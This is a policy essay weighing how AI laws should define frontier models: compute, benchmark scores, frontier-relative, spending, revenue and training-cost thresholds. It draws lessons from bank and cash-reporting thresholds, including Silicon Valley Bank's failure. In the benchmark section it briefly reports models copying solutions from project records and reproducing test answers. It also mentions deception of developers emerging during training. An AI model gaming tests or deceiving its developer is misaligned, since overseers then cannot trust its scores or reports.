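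OpenAI gave up on the test 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved reliably. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some checks, for example, rejected working code because it didn't use a function name that the problem had never mentioned. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, so the models had seen that material in training.

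About 82 of the test's problems, or 16%, are faulty. A capable model that had never seen the answers would therefore probably score no more than about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. A legal threshold of 85% on this test would mostly have detected memorization.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Less than five months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

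Developers want their models to do well on coding tests, but if a high score brought legal duties, they would have reason to avoid finding out what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider this especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

Test results also come later than compute figures, too late for some duties. Regulators can hardly tell a company how to handle its training data if the company learns only after training that the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous traits, such as deceiving the developer, may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. One purpose of regulating advanced AI is to learn which abilities are dangerous, but a capability threshold requires lawmakers to know that in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan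 would still consider a cautiously drafted capability trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, suggest counting users instead. They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft. Their premise is that risk grows with the number of people exposed, whatever the technology, and they argue that user numbers are hard to manipulate. The premise suits harms that come from wide use, such as a fault in a system that millions of people rely on. It fails for weapons, where one user can be enough to cause the harm. Users can also be counted only after release.

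### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

A frontier-relative threshold, like the formula that Erben and colleagues considered, moves with the largest training run to date. It usually covers models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives an example in which a regulator would set the reference run every three months. Any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute would have to meet extra reporting duties.

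Kumar and Manning forecast that a relative threshold would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Under the fixed threshold of 10^25 operations, the yearly number would rise from about 22 to 48 over the same period. A regulator with a relative threshold could plan its staffing with more confidence, although the 90% range for that threshold runs from 6 to 35 models a year.

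The steady count assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. It also depends on the largest run's share of the compute that goes into released models each year, which Kumar and Manning allow to range from 5% to 50%. If one company pulled far ahead, very few rivals would be within a factor of ten, and the law would stop covering models that were no less dangerous than before. The method reproduces past counts, but with wide margins. For 2023 it gives a range of 5 to 35 models, and the actual number was 11.

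Developers would also be less certain whether they exceed the threshold, because a company seldom knows how much compute its rivals have used. With Grok 4 as the reference, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 operations. If a rival has secretly finished a run ten times larger than Grok 4's, the true threshold is 5 × 10^26, and a company training a model with 10^26 operations has no way of knowing that the extra duties don't apply to it.

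A threshold tied to the largest training run to date can only rise, so public figures are more likely to understate it than overstate it. A developer that relies on those figures may comply when it doesn't have to, but it is unlikely to break the law by accident unless they are too high. Regulators could remove much of the guesswork by publishing the threshold every quarter, based on confidential reports like those that developers send to the EU's AI Office. However, the published number would reveal how far ahead the leading developer was.

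Similarly, under US drug law, the FDA approves a generic drug by comparing it with one already approved. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) presents this as a parallel to a relative definition of frontier AI. The parallel is weak on this point because a generic manufacturer can buy the original drug and analyze it, while an AI developer can't inspect a rival's training run.

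### Thresholds based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of particular models. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm operates. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Some of the risks they describe don't belong to any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A developer could report regularly on the abilities it has found in any of its systems.

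Their sample threshold is $1 billion in spending on general-purpose AI research and development, either in the past calendar year or planned for the current one. The premise is that the most serious risks arise at the companies that spend the most, and that this group changes more slowly than the models do. They count five to ten such firms in the United States. The EU's experience so far is consistent with this. Dozens of models had passed the Commission's threshold, but it sent its first safety questions to about ten companies.

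California and New York use revenue instead. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places the heavier duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. Developers below the revenue line must still publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents.

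Revenue is a weaker sign of importance than research spending. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion, spends $1.2 billion of it on research in a year and has nothing to sell yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would cover it, but the revenue line would not. The EU's turnover thresholds missed WhatsApp for the same reason. The New York line is also not adjusted for inflation, so it will slowly fall in real terms.

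Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such an attempt would be obvious.

A small firm with a dangerous model is harder to cover. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size because DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build an influential and possibly risky model. Such measures could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. The state laws exclude that company by also requiring a large training run, but a small firm that distills a dangerous model with little compute meets neither the size test nor the compute test, so it has no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, they "do not have any very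 good answer" for models behind the frontier. They think society would then have to invest heavily in protecting its infrastructure, and that the largest developers would still need special attention.

### Thresholds based on training cost

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost test after critics complained that cheaper compute would bring many ordinary models above 10^26.

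The cost test would have raised the effective threshold automatically whenever computing prices fell, so developers could have passed 10^26 operations at lower and lower cost without coming under the law. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If that price has since halved, the same sum pays for about 2.9 × 10^26.

This assumes that a $100 million project will remain exceptional. But frontier training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a sum that pays for a frontier run in one year would cover only about 2% of the cost of one three years later. A fixed dollar threshold therefore falls behind the frontier, though more slowly than a fixed number of operations does.

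Cost also depends on what a company counts. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of a more powerful DeepSeek model whose outputs helped train V3. They would count everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, except on work done only to reduce risk, and require itemized reports. Even with this accounting, they want regulators to revisit the thresholds every three to six months.

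According to the law firm Jones Walker, the first version of New York's RAISE Act had the same $100 million test. The amendments of March 2026 removed it. Governor Hochul's stated reason, in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was the general one that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Legislators then adopted California's definitions, which have no cost test. They therefore seem to have removed the test for the sake of uniformity, and there is no sign that anyone had found it unworkable.

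The change broadened New York's law by counting any model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, however little it cost. It narrowed the law by excluding distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also narrowed the law by using a $500 million revenue threshold, instead of a compute-based test, to decide which developers bear the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. As training gets cheaper, the lighter duties will apply to more small companies that the old cost test would have exempted.

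### Presumptions and combined tests

A wrong threshold does less damage if it only determines who bears the burden of proof. A developer whose model crosses California's threshold cannot contest the result, whereas crossing the EU's creates a presumption that the developer may rebut. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a danger from a model below the EU's threshold, and the Commission can then designate the model.

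The two routes are not equally easy. Because developers are supposed to succeed only "exceptionally" under the Act, Meyers and colleagues conclude that lawmakers worried more about missing a dangerous model than about regulating a harmless one. That choice assumes that nearly all the models above the threshold belong there. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. If only those above 10^26 belong, as the outside experts advising the Commission suggested, about two-thirds of the models above 10^25 would have grounds for an exemption that is meant to be exceptional.

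Meyers and colleagues expect the number to matter less as the AI Office gains experience. They think so few developers will build such models that officials can judge each case on better evidence. Merger authorities can't do this because they deal with companies from the whole economy. This approach works only if the AI Office has enough experts.

Laws can also combine two thresholds, and it matters whether a developer must meet both or only one. If it must meet both, one threshold can still limit who is covered after the other becomes too easy to meet. As more companies pass 10^26 operations, for example, those with low revenue remain exempt from the heavier duties in California and New York. But requiring both doesn't help when one threshold becomes too hard to meet. If a company can build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law doesn't cover it, however high its revenue.

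A law that applies when a developer meets either threshold has the opposite strengths. Casper and colleagues prefer this design because cost and compute don't always rise together. Data written by people is expensive but takes no compute to produce, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A developer could choose one kind of data to stay below a single threshold, but would find it harder to stay below both.

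Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another combination, in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly below that threshold. Under the combined design, the law would still cover o1-mini if OpenAI had trained another model above the threshold. The threshold would therefore have to be right only for each developer's largest model. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as a sensible intermediate step toward a threshold based on the company alone.

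### A definition that federal officials keep up to date

Others would let federal experts revise the definition continuously. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, notes that Illinois has joined California and New York in using 10^26 operations. A draft federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), uses the same figure. The Center argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover hundreds, and that state definitions may diverge. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, also recommends a federal definition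 that is updated over time, preferably based on capabilities and drawing on CAISI's advice.

A single federal definition would spare developers from tracking several state ones, and California's yearly review must already take federal law into account. But the Center wants the definition to depend on capabilities linked to mass casualties and similar harms and also to cover only a small number of models, and these aims can conflict. If two hundred models could one day help someone make a biological weapon, CAISI would have to give up one of the aims.

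The definition would also rely on capability tests, which can become outdated faster than agencies make rules. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite agency estimates of six months to more than four years for a new rule, with an average of three and a half years at the FDA. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than five months. Congress would therefore have to let CAISI work faster. It could authorize interim rules, or write the statute to adopt each new version of a technical standard automatically, as Congress does when it defines drugs by reference to the *United States Pharmacopoeia*. Agencies can't adopt future versions automatically in their own regulations, which must specify a particular version.

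### Which premises last longest

| Threshold | Premise | What the law gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | A score keeps its meaning | Duties before and during training |
| Distance from the largest run | Regulators know the largest run, and danger lies near it | Certainty for developers, and dangerous models that fall behind |
| Company spending or revenue | The main risks arise at a few large companies | Small firms with dangerous models |
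| Training cost | A given sum marks an exceptional project | Capable models that were cheap to train |
| Rebuttable presumption | Few models above the number are harmless | A quick and final answer |

The premise about companies is probably the most durable. The group of leading developers has grown much less than the number of models above 10^25 operations. Legislators would still have to raise a spending threshold from time to time, but setting it at the wrong level would matter less than it does for a compute threshold. If the leaders spend many times more than everyone else, thresholds of $1 billion and $2 billion may well cover the same companies.

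A company threshold suits duties that concern how a leading developer operates, such as protecting its models from theft or reporting incidents. It does not suit a law meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger. Such a law needs some test of capability, although the premise behind any particular test may last only a few months. The AI Act's power to designate individual models works better here than a fixed score, because officials can use whichever tests are still reliable when they decide.

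## When is it better to leave an outdated threshold alone?

Every measure that might replace training compute will also go out of date, so lawmakers will keep having to choose between revising a number and leaving it alone. Revision has drawbacks, because it disrupts people who already comply, and other parts of the law often change along with the number.

### The case for keeping the number

Companies plan around thresholds. Before 2018, unusually many American banks kept their assets just below $50 billion, the size at which stricter supervision began. After Congress moved that threshold, fewer banks clustered there, and new clusters formed just below $100 billion and $250 billion. Each change makes some earlier planning worthless, and companies that expect more changes have less reason to invest in complying now.

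A familiar threshold costs little to apply, even when it is wrong. American banks have reported cash transactions above $10,000 since 1972, so their software and staff training are built around that figure. If a threshold is only slightly wrong, changing the systems built around it may cost more than the correction is worth.

Reopening a law to update one number also lets legislators change the rest of it. The 2018 law that raised the bank threshold also exempted small banks from the Volcker Rule, which restricts trading for a bank's own profit, according to NYU's *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*. The law also cut reporting for the smallest banks and let well-run ones be examined less often, according to the Richmond Fed. Legislators who wanted only to update the threshold had to vote on all of these changes together.

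Requests for revision often come from those the threshold restricts. Almost 400 financial institutions lobbied for the 2018 law, according to testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2023), and the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank supported it. Their arguments may still be right, but legislators hear much less from the people a threshold protects, such as the dialysis patients in Wollmann's merger research.

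### Fifty billion dollars or 250

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. According to Liberty Street Economics (2021), the New York Fed's blog, regulators later thought this threshold might be too low because it burdened banks that posed no threat to financial stability. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets.

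Only a small part of that increase adjusted the old threshold for economic growth. The US economy grew by a little over a third in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that kept pace would have been just under $70 billion. The rest of the increase reflected a new judgment that much larger banks were safe enough to supervise less strictly.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and it had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10. Davis Polk's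 *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), a law firm's briefing for clients, cites an estimated loss of $16.1 billion to the federal deposit insurance fund.

### Did the higher threshold cause the failure?

The Fed published a review that April, overseen by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers first and the Fed's own supervisors second. But Barr's cover letter also concluded that "Regulatory standards for SVB were too low" and that the looser rules had not allowed for the wider damage such a failure could cause (Federal Reserve 2023).

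Fed staff compared the rules that applied to SVB with those it would have faced without the 2018 law and the regulations that followed it in 2019. One of the lost rules was a liquidity ratio:

liquidity ratio = assets the bank can quickly turn into cash ÷ net cash it would lose in 30 days of stress

The ratio must be at least 100%. The table gives the Federal Reserve's main estimates.

| Requirement | Rules that applied to SVB | Earlier rules | Would SVB have met the earlier rule? |
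|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day liquidity ratio | None | 100% | No: 91% in December 2022, 83% in February 2023 |
| One-year stable funding ratio | None | 100% | Yes |
| Counting losses on bonds available for sale against capital | Optional | Required | Probably: its capital ratio would have fallen from 12.1% to 10.4%, above the 7% banks generally need |
| First stress test run by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 | Unknown |

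To meet the full liquidity ratio, SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets in February 2023. That is a tenth of the $140 billion that depositors withdrew or were expected to withdraw in two days, so the extra assets alone would not have stopped the run. The stronger argument for the earlier rules is that they would have required SVB to publish its ratio every quarter and take yearly stress tests from 2020, and either might have led it to hold different assets. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

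Keeping the $50 billion threshold would not by itself have imposed the full liquidity ratio on SVB. That ratio applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Regulators dropped the foreign exposure condition in 2019, and SVB would have met it from 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that banks above $50 billion had faced a less stringent ratio. Fed staff estimated that SVB would have met a reduced version throughout its last year.

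Other reviewers put less blame on the law. The Fed's inspector general found that supervision "did not evolve with SVB's growth and increased complexity" (Federal Reserve OIG 2023). Davis Polk, whose clients include large banks, stresses that the inspector general blamed the 2018 law only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. During that period, supervisors believed they should treat it like a much smaller bank, and they spent fewer hours examining it as it grew. Davis Polk also cites a group led by Sheila Bair, a former head of the deposit insurance agency, which argued that supervisors should not have needed stricter standards to notice such basic mismanagement.

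In 2025 Michelle Bowman succeeded Barr and commissioned a new review from Starling, a consulting firm. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports its preliminary findings that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, and that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, caused their delay. In a June letter to Bowman, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators raised concerns that Starling had close ties to Quarles, an architect of the deregulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the new review an attempt to rewrite history.

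The reviews disagree mostly about why supervisors were slow. Starling's findings about this don't contradict the estimate that SVB would have failed the full liquidity ratio. SVB's failure is therefore weak evidence that Congress should have kept the $50 billion threshold forever. It is stronger evidence against raising a threshold fivefold at once, since the bank would have exceeded an updated threshold of about $70 billion by 2020. The failure also weakened the premise behind the higher threshold, because a bank well below $250 billion had threatened others.

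### When doing nothing changes the law

Leaving a number alone also has consequences. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, found that many American social programs that had survived repeated attempts to cut them still protected people less and less, because the risks people faced had changed and the programs had not. Political scientists call this policy drift. Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, explains why drift matters in the United States. So many people there can block a law that abolishing a program is very hard, but opponents who cannot repeal a program can still block updates to it, which attracts much less attention.

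Inflation has made the cash-reporting rule stricter. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which helps investigators trace criminal money, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept pace with prices. The 2023 rule therefore covered transactions worth more than about $1,400 in 1972 dollars, although nobody had voted for a threshold that low.

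Financial institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and annual filings have risen about 62% since 2002. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut annual filings by at least 90%. Law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4% of the decade's reports through the Treasury's portal.

That share is weaker evidence for a much higher threshold than it seems, because it still amounts to about nine million reports and investigators cannot know in advance which ones they will need. The GAO therefore asked the Treasury to study which reports go unused before deciding whether to raise the threshold or exempt more customers. The Treasury agreed, but the recommendation was still open in late 2025.

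In January 2026 a House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill to raise the threshold to $30,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026). The bill would then adjust the threshold for consumer prices every five years, according to its text from U.S. Congress. A Senate bill has similar terms, according to Congress.wiki's summary, and America's Credit Unions' *Updated CTR/SAR thresholds would be ‘targeted, commonsense regulatory reform’* asks for at least $30,000. Because $30,000 is less than half the inflation-adjusted figure, these proposals would reverse only part of inflation's effect on the threshold and write the rest into law.

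The Treasury could act without Congress because its own regulation sets the threshold. In July, legislators urged the head of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, to raise the threshold (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Treasury report on the subject was five years overdue. Bessent answered that the department might combine higher thresholds with credit for banks that have known a customer for a long time (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

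The Fed has also turned to indexation. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports Bowman's argument that a fixed dollar threshold can stop reflecting the policy judgment behind it. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, she testified on December 1 that the Fed was still developing a proposal to adjust such thresholds every five years. Small, regular adjustments would address the concern about drift without a jump like the one in 2018.

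### Measures short of revision

A regulator can reduce the harm from an outdated threshold before anyone changes it, for example by not enforcing the duty where it no longer makes sense. In July 2018, six weeks after Congress raised the bank threshold, the Fed announced how it would treat banks until it could rewrite its regulations. It told some banks that they no longer had to run their own stress tests, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The Fed had a firm legal basis because Congress had already changed the statute. A regulator that does this while the old statute stands can protect companies only from its own enforcement, as the Supreme Court held in the greenhouse gas case.

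Transition periods give a company time to comply after it crosses a threshold, but they can last too long. SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in 2021, and the bank failed before its first supervisory stress test, which was due in 2024. A transition should be short compared with the time the danger takes to grow. For AI developers that means months, since a company can train and release a new model well within a year.

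Regulators can also publish guidance on whom a rule is meant for. The European Commission could describe the kinds of older or weaker models above 10^25 operations that it will readily release from the systemic-risk duties. The guidance has to state precisely who remains covered. The Fed's supervisors read the 2018 law as a signal to supervise every bank between $50 billion and $100 billion more lightly, including one that was growing very fast.

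A temporary order can test a different threshold in a limited area. In 2025 FinCEN told money transfer businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transfers of $200 or more. *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold* describes how, six months later, officials raised the figure to $1,000, extended the order to whole counties and kept an end date. A national $200 threshold would have been much harder to correct.

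### A test for keeping or revising

These cases suggest that before changing an outdated threshold, lawmakers should ask whether it is too high or too low, how much harm the error does, whether they could reverse a mistaken correction, and whether they can change the number without reopening debate on the rest of the law.

The cash threshold is a good candidate for revision. It is too low, so it produces too many reports. The Treasury can raise it by regulation, and could lower it again if investigators lost useful evidence. The bank threshold of 2010 was a harder case. It was also somewhat too low, but setting it too high could cost billions of dollars in a weekend, and Congress changed much else in the same law.

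The EU's 10^25 threshold covers models far behind the frontier and misses distilled models that may be more dangerous. Raising it would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. The burden of leaving it unchanged is moderate so far, because the systemic-risk duties are demanding but fall on a small number of developers.

The harm from raising the threshold too far is harder to reverse. The Commission could lower it again within months, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights. Fear of reopening the law is often the best reason to leave a number in place, but it hardly applies here because the Commission can change this number by delegated act. The Commission's outside advisers also recommended 10^26, so support for a higher threshold isn't limited to regulated companies and sympathetic governments.

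The Commission therefore has a good case for raising the threshold, provided it first updates its criteria for designating models below the threshold and checks test results for models between 10^25 and 10^26. Until then, it can focus on the most advanced models and exempt the plainly harmless ones.

The case for leaving the American threshold of 10^26 alone is stronger. It will cover more models than legislators expected, but the duties are mostly to publish and report, and an unnecessary duty to publish is a small burden compared with an unnecessary duty to test. Raising the number would not bring small distilled models under the law, and lowering it enough to include them would also cover many ordinary models.

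California would also need a new statute to change the threshold, which would invite more of the bargaining that weakened SB 53 in 2025. New York and Illinois use the same figure, so a change in one state would end the uniformity that helps developers comply. For now, California's legislature would do better to keep the threshold at 10^26 operations and use the yearly reports to watch how many models cross it. That advice depends on the duties staying light. If a state began to require costly testing of every model above the threshold, the growing number of covered models would become a strong reason to revise it.
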